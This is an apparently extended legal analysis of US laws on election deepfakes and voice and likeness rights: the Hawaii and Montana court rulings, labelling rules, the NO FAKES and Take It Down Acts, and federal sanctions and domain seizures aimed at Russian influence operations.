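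Park's finding on fact-checking is the weakest of the three. The state's expert said that deepfakes spread too quickly for corrections to work, while the plaintiffs' expert said that corrections by ordinary users reduce the spread of misinformation. Park wrote that a judge deciding a case without a trial does not weigh the evidence, but she then found counter-speech viable "despite the competing evidence". An appeals court might object to that, but it would have a harder time rejecting her other two findings, because the experts agreed about voter education and the state offered no evidence that existing laws were inadequate.

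Clay Calvert's *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, traces the preference for counter-speech to *Whitney v. California* (1927), which held more speech to be the remedy "if there be time to expose through discussion the falsehood and fallacies". The long season covered by Hawaii's law made it hard for the state to argue that there was no time for such discussion. A state can plausibly claim this about a fake released the weekend before a vote, but not about one released in February.

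Park also found the Act too broad and too vague. It did not define "digital technology", so the term could include even a minor edit to a picture. Speakers had to guess whether a post risked changing votes, as did officials deciding whom to pursue.

Unlike California's ban, Act 191 covered flattering fakes as well as hostile ones, so Park did not think it was viewpoint-based on its face. She expected it to be viewpoint-based in practice, because no candidate would sue over a fake that helped them. But Act 191 let any candidate "likely to be injured" seek an injunction, so Green's opponent could have sued over a fake endorsement of Green. Minnesota's statute also covers both kinds of fake, so it could still face Park's objection.

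Satire mattered to the judges in both the California and Hawaii cases, but Park's reasoning about less restrictive alternatives would apply equally to a law that exempted satire, as Montana's did. Wiley Rein's alert is therefore too simple in attributing the two rulings to the laws' failure to exempt it.

### Pride flags and a gas pump

In spring 2026 a political committee called Accountability in State Government sent mailers attacking three Montana Republicans running for the legislature. Its treasurer, Dan Bartel, is a former Republican state senator. Two mailers used real photographs of Jennifer Carlson and Eric Albus, with pride flags and pronoun buttons added. The third showed Llew Jones with a gas pump that poured out dollar bills and charged an "Arm" and a "Leg", a reference to his vote for a higher gas tax.

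According to Drew, in *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*, the flags referred indirectly to Carlson and Albus's votes for an annual bill that funds museums, symphonies and other cultural groups. The mailers accused three of the groups it funded of pushing a "woke agenda". The 2023 bill passed the state House 95–5, and Bartel himself voted for it in the Senate. His lawyer said Bartel now regarded the vote as a mistake. Albus said he had voted against every "gender ideology" bill in the session.

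Nobody could mistake the gas pump for a real photograph. The flags are a closer call, because a candidate could hold one, and a voter who glanced at the mailer might think that Carlson had. Carlson called the alteration "a form of identity theft". Drew's report was also an example of counter-speech working, since it gave readers the voting record that the mailers left out, but it is unclear whether it reached the people who had received the mailers.

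All three candidates complained to the Commissioner of Political Practices, who enforces Montana's campaign laws. They relied on Senate Bill (SB) 25, which the legislature had passed the year before.

### Montana's ladder of penalties

The Montana Legislature's *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* (2025) applies only to people and groups "working in an official election capacity" who pay for or sponsor an ad. This is a much smaller group than Hawaii's "any person", though the Act does not define "official election capacity". The Act exempts satire and parody and protects internet services that carry other people's material. In a civil suit, the candidate must prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil suits usually require.

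SB 25 was harsher in other respects. Bartel's lawyers pointed out that it covers sponsors who "should have known" that an ad was a deepfake (Monforton and Schulman (2026), *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). Minnesota dropped a similar standard from its law in 2024. Bartel's lawyers also objected that the Montana law requires no likelihood of harm, only an intent to injure a reputation or deceive a voter.

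The first finding against a sponsor brings a civil fine. The commissioner must refer a second finding against the same sponsor for prosecution as a misdemeanour, with up to six months in jail, and a third for prosecution as a felony, with up to two years in prison. The Act does not require the findings to come from different elections. Bartel faced three complaints over three mailers in one primary season, so if the commissioner had upheld them all, the last could have led to a felony charge.

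Candidates can also sue, and courts must give their cases priority if they show present or ongoing harm. Those who win get an injunction and their legal costs without proving any loss. The text of the law allows punitive damages of up to $10,000 only if they also prove actual damages, although the brief describes that sum as available without such proof.

The Act is unclear about when it applies. It covers ads "within 60 days of the initiation of voting". Some news reports take this to mean the 60 days before an election, while Bartel's lawyers take it to mean the 60 days before voting begins. If the lawyers are right, the ban ends on the day voting opens, when a late fake becomes hardest to rebut.

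### The exemption that took four months

Carlson filed her complaint on April 20. Nine days later, Commissioner Chris Gallus wrote to Bartel that he was investigating and set a deadline for a reply. Bartel and the committee sued on May 6. *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, AI Challenge Watch's case page, gives the timeline.

On August 20, the day before an injunction hearing, Gallus said that the images fell "squarely" within definitions of satire and that he would dismiss all three complaints. He said the facts needed no further investigation, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). The institute, which also represents Kohls, suspected that the state was trying to avoid a ruling.

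Whatever the motive, if the images were so clearly satire, Gallus could have said so in April instead of in August, after the primary. For a satirist, an exemption that an official takes four months to apply is not much better than none, and the Act sets no deadline for that decision.

Gallus's declaration did not end the lawsuit, because it covered only the three AI mailers already sent and Bartel wanted to send more before the November election. Judge Susan Watters agreed that Bartel and the committee still had reason to fear enforcement, given the earlier complaints and how Gallus had handled them (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*).

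### Why "intent to injure" takes a side

On September 16 Watters held that SB 25 was probably unconstitutional and granted a preliminary injunction. According to AI Challenge Watch's summary, she found the law content-based and viewpoint-based. She accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest but held that the law was not narrowly tailored to it.

The law's definition of a deepfake explains the finding about viewpoint. The ad must depict a candidate or party, and its maker must intend either to injure their reputation or to "otherwise deceive a voter". If one committee adds a pride flag to Carlson's photograph to turn conservative voters against her, the picture meets the definition because the committee intends to damage her reputation. If another adds a military medal to make her look brave, the picture meets the definition only if a prosecutor can prove an intent to deceive.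 The law therefore treats critics more severely than supporters, and MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes it as a rule for negative ads.

Montana could point out that the phrase "or otherwise deceive a voter" covers the medal too, but that helps the state only if the words about injury add nothing. Legislators could have avoided the problem by deleting those words and requiring an intent to deceive in every case. The preamble to SB 25 would still have been awkward, because it expresses concern about "false, negative portrayals" of officeholders and candidates but does not mention false praise.

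Removing the words would not have saved the law from strict scrutiny, since it would still single out speech about candidates. But it would have given the state a better answer to the charge that legislators had written a law to protect themselves. Matthew Monforton, one of Bartel's lawyers, made that charge when he called them "the biggest crybabies in the nation".

### An injunction for two plaintiffs

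Watters limited the injunction against SB 25 to Bartel and his committee, citing *Trump v. CASA, Inc.*, a Supreme Court decision on how far a court's order may reach beyond the people who sued. The law therefore remained in force against every other sponsor in Montana during the November 2026 election.

A second committee printing the same jokes would have had to file its own lawsuit or add the label. It would probably have won quickly by citing Watters's ruling, but many small groups don't have a lawyer or a few months to spare. Limiting the ruling to the committee that sued has some benefit for the state, which could still enforce the law against a truly deceptive fake, such as a recording of a candidate announcing their withdrawal. But the limit is strange for a law that the judge thought favoured one side, because that defect is in the law's text and does not depend on who is speaking.

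The order also seems to leave candidates free to sue. Lutey reports that it stops the commissioner and the attorney general from policing Bartel's ads. Those two and a county attorney were the only defendants, and no candidate was a party. If Carlson sued, Bartel would have to persuade another judge, though that judge would probably find Watters's reasoning convincing.

Park's order in Hawaii, by contrast, permanently bars the state defendants from enforcing Act 191 and does not limit that protection to the plaintiffs. It is also a final ruling, while Watters decided only that Bartel was likely to win.

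### What the labels would have required

Janet Ellis, the Democratic state senator who sponsored Montana's SB 25, told KTVQ that the law "doesn't prohibit that from going up. It just requires disclosure" (*Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*, 2026). Hawaii and Montana set very different disclosure terms.

| | Hawaii | Montana |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A notice that the material was manipulated and shows something that did not occur | A fixed sentence ending "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful" |
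| Video | On screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text | Readable throughout, at least 4% of the picture's height |
| Still image or print | At least as large as the largest text in the image | Bold, at least 12-point type in print |
| Audio | Read aloud at the beginning and the end | At least 8 seconds, at the beginning or the end |
| Source | If the fake is made from existing material, a citation to the original | Not required |

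Hawaii's size rule would have required a notice as large as the largest text in O'Brien's pictures, the slogan on the governor's sign, and a notice that size would have overwhelmed them. O'Brien would also have had to cite the original photograph. Park held that such a compelled notice is itself a content-based regulation of speech, and she quoted Mendez's line from the California case about killing the joke.

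Montana's rule is less burdensome in print, where a line of 12-point type takes up little of a mailer. On radio, an eight-second disclaimer would leave only two seconds of a ten-second ad for the message. The Supreme Court upheld a disclaimer half that long over Citizens United's objection, but under a test that Park refused to apply to notices on satire.

The wording of the required disclaimer is a bigger problem than its length. Sponsors must state that artificial intelligence edited the image, but the Act also covers fakes made with "other digital technology". Someone who added a flag with ordinary photo software would therefore have to print a false statement about how they did it. Sponsors must also call their own ad false. Bartel regards the flag as a fair symbol of how Carlson voted, and his complaint objected to labelling protected speech as deceptive. A notice reading "This photograph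 has been altered" would tell voters what they need to know without implying that the ad's message is false.

### Is a label the milder remedy?

A labelling requirement restricts speech less than Minnesota's ban, which can send someone to jail for an unlabelled fake and doesn't specify how to label one to avoid liability. But under strict scrutiny, courts also compare the requirement with measures that restrict no speech, such as fact-checking, voter education and existing fraud laws. Those measures don't require anyone to say anything, so a labelling requirement looks restrictive beside them. The state must then show that its label would achieve its goal and that these measures would not.

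Park's opinion in the Hawaii case discusses research on user fact-checking and media literacy, but no evidence that viewers notice labels or change their minds because of them. The federal campaign ads described earlier suggest that viewers may miss labels. Even a forensics expert at first missed the notice on the Talarico ad, and phones hid the one on the Ossoff video.

These are anecdotes, but they suggest that sponsors tend to design notices that viewers overlook. Montana's rules address both failures. An online notice must be visible "without the user taking any action", which the Ossoff label was not, and a video notice must be clearly readable throughout, which the Talarico label was not. If those rules are enough to make people notice the labels, Montana could defend them as a modest fix for a known trick. If voters notice only labels as large as Hawaii's, Montana has a harder choice,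 because a court may reject a requirement for labels that large.

A state drafting a new law could improve its chances by requiring labels only on paid ads by campaigns and committees, as Montana nearly did, and exempting individuals who share a joke. The Supreme Court had campaigns and committees in mind when it considered disclosures in 2010. Voters also have a stronger claim to know that a committee has invented a quotation than that O'Brien has put a sign in the governor's hands in a picture. The Montana mailers already named the committee that paid for them, so the missing information was about the picture.

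A labelling law's chances in court also depend on which federal circuit the state is in. California, Hawaii and Montana are in the Ninth Circuit, where judges must follow the 2024 decision on compelled notices that Mendez relied on. Washington is in the same circuit, and its law, which requires both a visible label and metadata, is the most exposed to the next challenge. Judges in New Mexico and Mississippi can disagree with that decision and could apply the easier test from *Citizens United* to a short, factual label on a paid ad.

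## Rights over name, voice and likeness

Most state laws on election deepfakes protect candidates, and only for a set period before a vote. An official can also sue as a private person, with the same claims as an actor whose face is used in an advertisement without permission. Those claims are available at any time, whether or not the official is running for office. But courts and legislatures shaped most of them with advertising in mind, so they work much better against a fake that sells something than against one that attacks a politician.

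Ruth Delaney is a hypothetical senator from California whose cloned voice is used in two ads to say things she never said. In September, a company that sells joint-pain pills runs an online ad in which the clone says she takes them every morning. In October, a political committee uses the same clone in an attack ad, in which it promises to raise the retirement age to 72.

### What California's statute covers

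The right of publicity is a state-law right to control the use, mostly commercial, of one's name, voice and likeness. No federal law protects these as such, as the law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman (2026) notes, and the state rules differ. Under California's *Civil Code section 3344*, Delaney would have to show that:

1. the company used her name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness;
2. it did so knowingly;
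3. it did so on a product, or to advertise or sell one;
4. she had not consented;
5. the use injured her.

If she wins, the company owes her $750 or her actual losses, whichever is greater, plus its profits from the ad, and the court can add punitive damages. She can also ask for an emergency order. If a judge orders the ad taken down, the company has two business days to comply unless the order sets another deadline.

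The pill advertisement seems to meet all five conditions, but the word "voice" may not cover an imitation. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), Bette Midler had declined to appear in a Ford commercial, and Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. The Ninth Circuit held that section 3344 did not apply, because the voice on the recording was the backing singer's. Midler could still sue under California's judge-made law, which forbids advertisers to deliberately imitate a famous singer's distinctive voice.

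Software built from recordings of Delaney probably reproduces her own voice, though the pill company could argue that a clone is an imitation too, since she never spoke the words. In July 2025 a federal judge in Manhattan let two voice actors sue the AI company Lovo over clones of their voices under New York's publicity statute.

The attack ad fails the third condition because the committee isn't selling anything. It is also expressly exempt, because section 3344 does not require consent for uses in connection with news, public affairs or "any political campaign". The winning side recovers its legal fees, so a senator who sued and lost would have to pay the committee's.

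In California, using someone's signature in a political campaign without authorisation is a crime, and the victim can also sue, according to Right of Publicity Roadmap, an online guide to these laws. So a committee that forged Delaney's signature on a mailer would be in more legal trouble under these older laws than one that forged her voice. The distinction made sense when a signature was the usual proof of personal approval and hardly anyone could fake a voice.

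### A poster, a bus advertisement and a doll

Politicians had trouble with publicity claims long before AI, even when the defendant was plainly making money. In 1968 the television comedian Pat Paulsen ran a mock campaign for president, and a company sold a poster of him with the words "For President". Paulsen sued under New York's statute on the use of a person's name or picture for advertising or trade. In *Paulsen v. Personality Posters* (1968), the judge refused to stop the sales, reasoning that even a mock campaign was a matter of public interest and that a poster about it was protected in much the same way as a news photograph.

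*New York* magazine bought advertising space on city buses and described itself there as "possibly the only good thing in New York Rudy hasn't taken credit for". The Metropolitan Transportation Authority removed the ads after the office of Rudolph Giuliani, then mayor of New York City, complained that they used his name commercially without his consent. The magazine sued the authority, and the Second Circuit ruled in its favour in *New York Magazine v. Metropolitan Transportation Authority* (1998), mainly because a public body had suppressed speech in advance without the safeguards that courts require. The ruling did not settle whether Giuliani would have won a lawsuit of his own, but it suggests that an official who wants an agency to remove a fake will face a harder First Amendment argument than one who sues its maker.

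Arnold Schwarzenegger had the strongest factual case of the three. In 2004, when he was governor of California, his production company sued an Ohio business that sold a bobblehead doll of him in a suit, with an ammunition belt and an assault rifle. The sellers called the doll political satire, while his side said it traded on his fame as a film star. They settled that summer, so no judge ruled on the dispute. The settlement let the company keep selling the doll without the gun, and some of the money went to an after-school charity he supported.

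If the case had continued, the sellers would have relied on the "transformative use" test, which the California Supreme Court adopted in 2001 in a dispute over T-shirts of the Three Stooges. The defence succeeds if the maker has added enough creative expression that the likeness becomes raw material for something new, instead of being the main thing on sale. A doll that turns a governor into a gunman has a fair claim to this defence, but a faithful clone of an official has a weaker one. In 2011 a California appeals court rejected the defence for a video game whose characters were lifelike copies of the band No Doubt.

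### Endorsement and reputation

The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, would give Delaney a second claim against the pill company. It forbids false representations, made in connection with goods or services, that are likely to confuse people about who sponsors or approves of them. Lawyers call this false endorsement. The singer Tom Waits won such a claim against Frito-Lay, which had advertised corn chips with an imitation of his voice. The Ninth Circuit upheld the jury's finding in 1992.

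Delaney would find it harder than Waits did to identify an injury. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs suing under the Lanham Act's false-advertising provision must show harm to a commercial interest in their reputation or sales, and many judges require the same in endorsement cases. Waits had a singing career to protect, but a sitting senator is not supposed to sell endorsements, so it is less clear what commercial interest of hers the company harmed. A governor who used to be a film star could show such harm more easily.

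Political groups can be sued for false endorsement. In 2009 a federal judge in Los Angeles refused to dismiss such a claim by the singer Jackson Browne, a Democrat, over an ad for John McCain's presidential campaign that used one of Browne's songs. The case later settled. Browne feared that listeners would think he supported McCain, but nobody who hears the attack ad will think that Delaney supports the committee. The claim would be much stronger against a fake in which her voice endorses her opponent.

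Defamation, by contrast, is a weaker claim against the pill company than against the makers of the attack ad. The pill company knew that Delaney had never said the words, which should satisfy the actual malice rule. But praising a legal product isn't disgraceful, so she would have to argue that listeners thought she was profiting from her office. The attack ad does more damage, though its makers could reply that supporting a higher retirement age is unpopular rather than shameful.

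In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a psychoanalyst accused a journalist of making up his words. The Supreme Court held that deliberately altering a quotation amounts to knowing falsehood only if the change materially alters the meaning. If Delaney had called for a retirement age of 72 in a speech, it would be very hard to sue over a clone repeating it. The same rule protects the Schumer video, apart from the grin, because the AI-made Chuck Schumer repeats a remark about the shutdown that the real Schumer made. It gives much less protection to the fake Ossoff speech. Delaney's case would not reach a jury before the election.

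### Tennessee drops the sales requirement

Tennessee's ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security) of 2024 removes two of the obstacles in California's statute. It defines a voice to include a simulation, so a company can't argue that a clone is only an imitation. It also applies to anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public knowing that the person has not authorised it, even if nothing is for sale. Makers of tools whose main purpose is to copy identifiable people without permission can be liable too. Legislators had the state's music industry in mind, and the Act lets record labels enforce the rights of artists under contract to them (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026).

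If Delaney represented Tennessee, she would have a strong case there against the pill company and a plausible one against the committee. The committee would rely on the Act's exception for comment, criticism, satire and parody, but that exception applies only to the extent that the First Amendment already protects the use. A judge would therefore have to decide whether the Constitution protects a realistic fake quotation in an attack ad. The judges in the California and Hawaii cases resolved a similar question against the state.

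### The removal duty already in force

None of these laws requires platforms to act quickly. Congress imposed that duty in the Take It Down Act of May 2025, but only for sexual images. The Act's sponsor, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, described a student who used AI to make a nude picture of a classmate and shared it with the whole school, in a speech recorded in the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Requests* (2024). He said her parents reported it to the social media company without success.

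The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 2026 it has also required websites and apps that host users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty.

Officials have the same protection as anyone else, so a senator can demand the removal of a pornographic fake. The Act does not cover Delaney's two ads because it applies only to intimate images. The criminal offence excludes fakes of adults when what they show is a matter of public concern, but the removal duty has no similar exception. A politician could therefore demand the removal of a crude but plainly satirical nude, and a platform would have little reason to refuse, since the Act shields good-faith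 removals from lawsuits. President Trump told Congress in March 2025, perhaps jokingly, that he planned to use the bill for himself.

### What the NO FAKES Act would add

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would create the first general federal right over a person's voice and likeness. Amy Klobuchar, one of its sponsors, wrote in the *New York Times* in August 2025 about a fake video, based on footage of her at a Senate hearing, in which her cloned voice made vulgar remarks about a jeans advertisement. She wrote that TikTok removed the video and Meta labelled it, but X refused to take it down.

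The bill would give every individual the right to authorise "digital replicas", meaning newly made, highly realistic, computer-generated versions of their voice or appearance. The right is a form of property. People could license it but not sell it outright during their lifetime, and their heirs could hold it for up to 70 years after death if they kept using it. Anyone who knowingly made an unauthorised replica available to the public would be liable for actual damages or a fixed sum, whichever was greater:

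| Who is liable | Fixed sum |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A company or committee that isn't an online service | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that tried in good faith to follow the removal rules | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that did not | $5,000 per copy or display, up to $750,000 per work |

The bill would go much further than the election laws. It would apply year-round, protect officials who aren't candidates, and bind outside groups such as the National Republican Senatorial Committee. Delaney would not have to prove that anyone believed the fake or that it harmed her, and disclosing the use of AI would not be a defence. The bill probably would not cover the Rubio voicemails, because it concerns replicas made available to the public.

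Under the bill, a platform would keep its protection from liability by removing a replica as soon as was "technologically and practically feasible" after a valid notice. Sites and apps that mainly carry users' uploads, the largest group of platforms, would also have to catch later uploads of the same file by matching its digital fingerprint. California's removal law for election deepfakes failed because of Section 230. The bill would avoid that problem by classing the new right as intellectual property, which Section 230 does not cover. It would leave state laws on election deepfakes in place, so Delaney could use both the bill and those laws.

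### Does the bill reach attack ads?

The bill's exclusions determine whether it covers the October ad. It would not apply to a relevant replica in a genuine news or public affairs report, a replica in a documentary or biographical work, or a fleeting use. It would also exclude "bona fide" criticism, commentary, satire, parody and scholarship, as long as the use serves the public interest.

The committee would call its ad criticism, and it would have a good argument under the bill's wording. The documentary exclusion does not apply if the replica creates a false impression that the person really took part, but the exclusion for commentary and criticism has no such condition. Delaney would reply that having her replica make a promise she never made is not "bona fide" criticism. At least one sponsor seems to agree. According to the Cato Institute, Senator Peter Welch of Vermont told the Judiciary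 Committee that the law was needed to stop an AI ad attacking Becca Balint, a Vermont congresswoman, because the ad "was not satire". If judges accepted that reading, the bill would cover much of what the Federal Election Commission declined to regulate.

The bill would then face the constitutional objections that defeated California's and Hawaii's laws. It has one advantage over AB 2839, California's ban on deceptive fakes of candidates, because it covers flattering replicas as well as hostile ones. But, as Judge Park said of Hawaii's law, politicians are unlikely to sue over fakes that help them.

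Supporters can answer that the bill protects property instead of policing truth. In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977), the Supreme Court held that a television station could be liable for broadcasting a human cannonball's entire 15-second act without permission. The case supports the pill claim more than the attack-ad claim, because Zacchini made his living from the act that the station gave away, while a senator doesn't sell speeches about the retirement age.

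### Takedowns in October

Civil-liberties groups worry more about the bill's takedown notices than about lawsuits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups signed a letter against the bill, arguing that platforms would remove content before checking whether the complaint was valid. The bill's text supports this concern in the case of satire. It limits a platform's liability to actual damages if the platform reasonably but wrongly decides that something isn't a digital replica, but not if it reasonably but wrongly decides that a replica is parody.

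Cato cites a tech trade association's estimate that about 1,300 uploads could expose a service to $1 billion in liability. The estimate uses the top rate, which applies to platforms that made no good-faith effort to comply. At the good-faith rate, the same uploads would cost about $32 million, which a large company could absorb but a small forum could not. Cato also warns of broad filters that would remove all similar content, but the bill requires platforms to match only copies of the same file, so an edited copy would usually get through.

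The schedule would cause more trouble in a campaign. A person whose post is removed can send a counter-notice, signed before a notary and under penalty of perjury, explaining for instance that the post is parody. The platform may then restore the post but doesn't have to, and it must wait at least 14 days to keep its protection. If the rule had applied in 2026, a committee that sent its counter-notice on October 21 could not have had its ad restored until November 4, the day after the midterm elections, unless the platform gave up that protection. A senator's lawyers could keep a lawful ad offline through the end of a campaign by sending one letter.

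The bill sets a penalty of at least $25,000 for each dishonest notice, including any sent without considering the exclusions in good faith. That would deter an ordinary person, but a Senate campaign might willingly pay it to keep material offline for two weeks, although it would also risk an embarrassing lawsuit.

Critics also object to how easily the bill would expose anonymous speakers. Once the right holder supplied the notice and a sworn statement of purpose, a court clerk would order the platform to identify the poster without a judge's review. This procedure would help Delaney find out who was behind the attack ad, but an official could also use it to unmask a critic. Cato points out that courts usually ask for more evidence before unmasking a speaker.

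Some objections to the NO FAKES Act are out of date. *The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression*, published by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, gives the hypothetical example of a teacher facing damages for showing a class an AI video of Ronald Reagan. It addresses the 2025 version, and the current one exempts accredited nonprofit schools and their staff when they have no commercial purpose. FIRE's warning that politicians might sue journalists who show a fake in order to report on it is still worth taking seriously. The news exclusion should protect those journalists, but they might have to prove in court that the clip was relevant.

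EFF also fears that people will sign away rights to their likeness in contracts they barely read. The bill requires a signed licence that describes the intended uses and lasts no more than ten years, except where a union agreement governs it. Such long licences are a much greater concern for background actors than for senators.

The sponsors reply that they have already answered the main free-speech concerns. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware, the lead sponsor, called the bill a "real compromise" after long negotiations, Roll Call reported, and YouTube, TikTok and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA support it. The sponsors' main safeguards, the exclusions and the counter-notice, would probably protect a satirist who has a lawyer and can wait, but they would do much less for one whose satire is about a vote only days away.

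### One senator's objection

The bill is the fourth version in about three years, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on June 18, 2026, although four senators, including Cruz, raised concerns, mostly about free speech.

On September 30 Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, another lead sponsor, asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. Cruz objected, asking whether the law might cover satire by *The Onion* or the AI videos that Trump often posts, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Blackburn answered that the bill was aimed at scams that would be illegal offline, and Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz said he was happy to keep working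 on the bill.

The sponsors have until this Congress ends in early January 2027. An objection like Cruz's doesn't necessarily stop a bill from becoming law. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz's Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake 'Revenge Porn'* recorded that Cruz asked for unanimous consent for his own Take It Down bill in September 2024 and Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey blocked it. The bill became law eight months later, in the next Congress.

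## Russian influence operations and enforcement abroad

The NO FAKES Act would let officials sue people who clone their voices, but a judgment would do little against someone in Moscow who will never come to court or pay. The federal government has relied mainly on sanctions and laws that apply to financial transactions to combat fakes from abroad.

In September 2024 the Justice Department seized 32 web domains from a Russian propaganda campaign known as Doppelganger. That same month, someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister, drew Senator Ben Cardin into a video call. At the end of December the Treasury Department imposed sanctions on a Moscow group that it accused of producing deepfakes and doctoring a video about a vice-presidential candidate.

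| | Doppelganger | Moscow group | Cardin call |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the fake copied | News sites | News sites, and apparently a witness | A former foreign minister |
| Whom the government named | Three Russian companies and a senior Kremlin official | A research centre and its director | Nobody |
| Law | Sanctions, money-laundering and trademark law | Sanctions for election interference | None, as far as is known |
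| Result | The government took 32 web addresses | Any American assets are frozen | Cardin ended the call |

### Fake newspapers, fake witnesses and fake officials

Only the Cardin caller impersonated an official, and that official was foreign. Doppelganger's operators posed as newspapers and ordinary Americans. The doctored video in the Treasury case was apparently one that accused Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota and Democratic nominee for vice president, of abuse. Viewers might have believed the accusation, but they would not have thought Walz was speaking.

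The legal remedies depend on what the faker copies. News organisations own registered trademarks in their names and logos, while politicians seldom register theirs. California's and Montana's election laws focused on fakes of politicians, so they probably would not have covered a fake accuser. Minnesota's law might, because it isn't limited to fakes of candidates.

### How the copied sites worked

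In the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), an FBI agent stated that three Russian companies had run the Doppelganger scheme since at least 2022 under the direction of Sergei Kiriyenko, President Putin's first deputy chief of staff. Social Design Agency and Structura copied the websites of real outlets, including Fox News and the *Washington Post*, while ANO Dialog ran invented news brands.

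One fake site, washingtonpost.pm, copied the *Washington Post*. Its menu and logo linked to the genuine site, and its false articles carried the name and photograph of a real *Post* journalist. One article called American support for Ukraine "a waste of lives and money".

The site worked only through a full link to a particular article, so anyone who typed in the bare address got a blank page or an error. The operators posted those links in social media comments, using fake profiles of Americans. They also bought advertisements, some made with AI.

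The agent could identify the people in charge because the FBI had obtained the companies' own records. Investigators rarely have such strong evidence of who made a fake. Ilya Gambashidze, who founded Social Design Agency and Structura, took notes on at least 20 meetings at the Russian Presidential Administration between April 2022 and April 2023. His notes describe a man called "SVK", Kiriyenko's initials, approving and rejecting propaganda ideas.

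### Why the government could take the domains

No federal law bans foreign propaganda as such. Prosecutors built their main argument on how the operators had paid for their web addresses:

1. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared a national emergency block the property of foreigners who threaten the country. The Treasury Department put Kiriyenko on its sanctions list in March 2021 and added Gambashidze, Social Design Agency and Structura in March 2024.
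2. Americans may not supply people on the list with goods or services without a licence. People working for them had leased most of the 32 addresses from American companies, which did not know who their customers were.
3. The customers paid from abroad, and sending money into the United States to promote a sanctions violation is money laundering.
4. The government may seize property involved in money laundering, including a web address.

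Violating sanctions is a crime only if done wilfully. On the day Treasury listed Gambashidze, FBI agents told a relative of his, an American citizen, about the sanctions. Two weeks later the relative confirmed that Gambashidze knew and had replied that "what they say about me is not completely true".

Trademark law supplied a second ground, but only for the sites that copied registered logos. It fits less well because the offence is trafficking in counterfeit goods or services for commercial advantage or private financial gain, and Doppelganger gave its articles away. Prosecutors could answer that financial gain under the statute includes the expected receipt of "anything of value", and that a public relations company like Social Design Agency presumably expected to be paid.

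A judge needs only probable cause to approve a seizure and hears only from the government at that stage. The owners can contest it afterwards, but only in an American court.

The domain name system matches each web address to a computer. When the government seizes a domain, the American company that keeps the domain's record changes it, and visitors stop reaching the operators' computer. The seizure leaves that computer and the articles on it in place.

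Operators can therefore buy a new address and continue. Doppelganger's readers came through links, so they didn't need to know a site's address. After the United States seized Press TV's .com address in 2021, the Iranian state broadcaster continued at an address ending in .ir, which American companies do not control.

The German Marshall Fund's *DOJ vs. Doppelganger* concludes that American action has not deterred the country's adversaries, and the Doppelganger campaign's history supports this. In July 2023, the European Union imposed sanctions on the network and a French government agency publicly described its copied sites. The U.S. Treasury imposed its own sanctions in March 2024, after counting more than 60 such sites. The Justice Department still found 32 web domains to seize that September.

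The seizure's main effect was probably to expose the campaign. The 277-page filing includes the operators' own planning documents. Attorney General Merrick Garland said one of these listed securing Russia's preferred result in the 2024 election as a goal, according to the Justice Department. Voters learned this two months before the election, much sooner than they would have from a trial.

The sanctions argument would apply equally to a fake of an official, since it doesn't depend on what a site publishes. If a sanctioned group put a fake clip of the fictional Governor Marsh on a site with an American domain name, the government could seize the domain, but it would have no domain to seize if the group posted the clip from an ordinary account on X.

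### Sanctions without a trial

Aleksandr Dugin, a nationalist writer already under American sanctions, founded the Moscow-based Center for Geopolitical Expertise. In *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, the Treasury Department said that an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had directed the center's staff and its director, Valery Korovin, to run operations against the 2024 presidential election.

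The centre allegedly built its own server for AI tools because foreign web-hosting companies would have blocked its work. The GRU helped pay the rent on the apartment that housed the server. The centre filled at least 100 imitation news sites with false stories that seemed to confirm one another.

Treasury did not identify the doctored video or say that the centre used AI to make it. In its release, Treasury accused the centre of producing deepfakes but mentioned the video separately, as something the centre "manipulated". Stein (2024) noted that intelligence officials had blamed Moscow in October for a faked video accusing Walz of abuse, which is very probably the video Treasury meant.

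Treasury relied mainly on Executive Order 13848, which President Trump signed in September 2018. It allows sanctions on anyone who has engaged in, sponsored, concealed or been complicit in foreign interference in an American election. The order applies regardless of the method of interference, and the government doesn't have to prove its case to a jury. A sanctioned person can ask Treasury to lift the sanctions or can challenge them in court.

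The sanctions freeze anything the centre or Korovin owns in the United States, as well as any company in which they own at least half. Americans may not send them money or provide them with services, and foreign banks that deal with them risk being sanctioned too. These restrictions can ruin a business that needs dollars, but they are a much lighter burden on a propaganda office that has a GRU sponsor and probably no American bank account.

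The release also mentions "U.S.-based facilitators" who received GRU money. American police could actually arrest those people, but Treasury named none of them.

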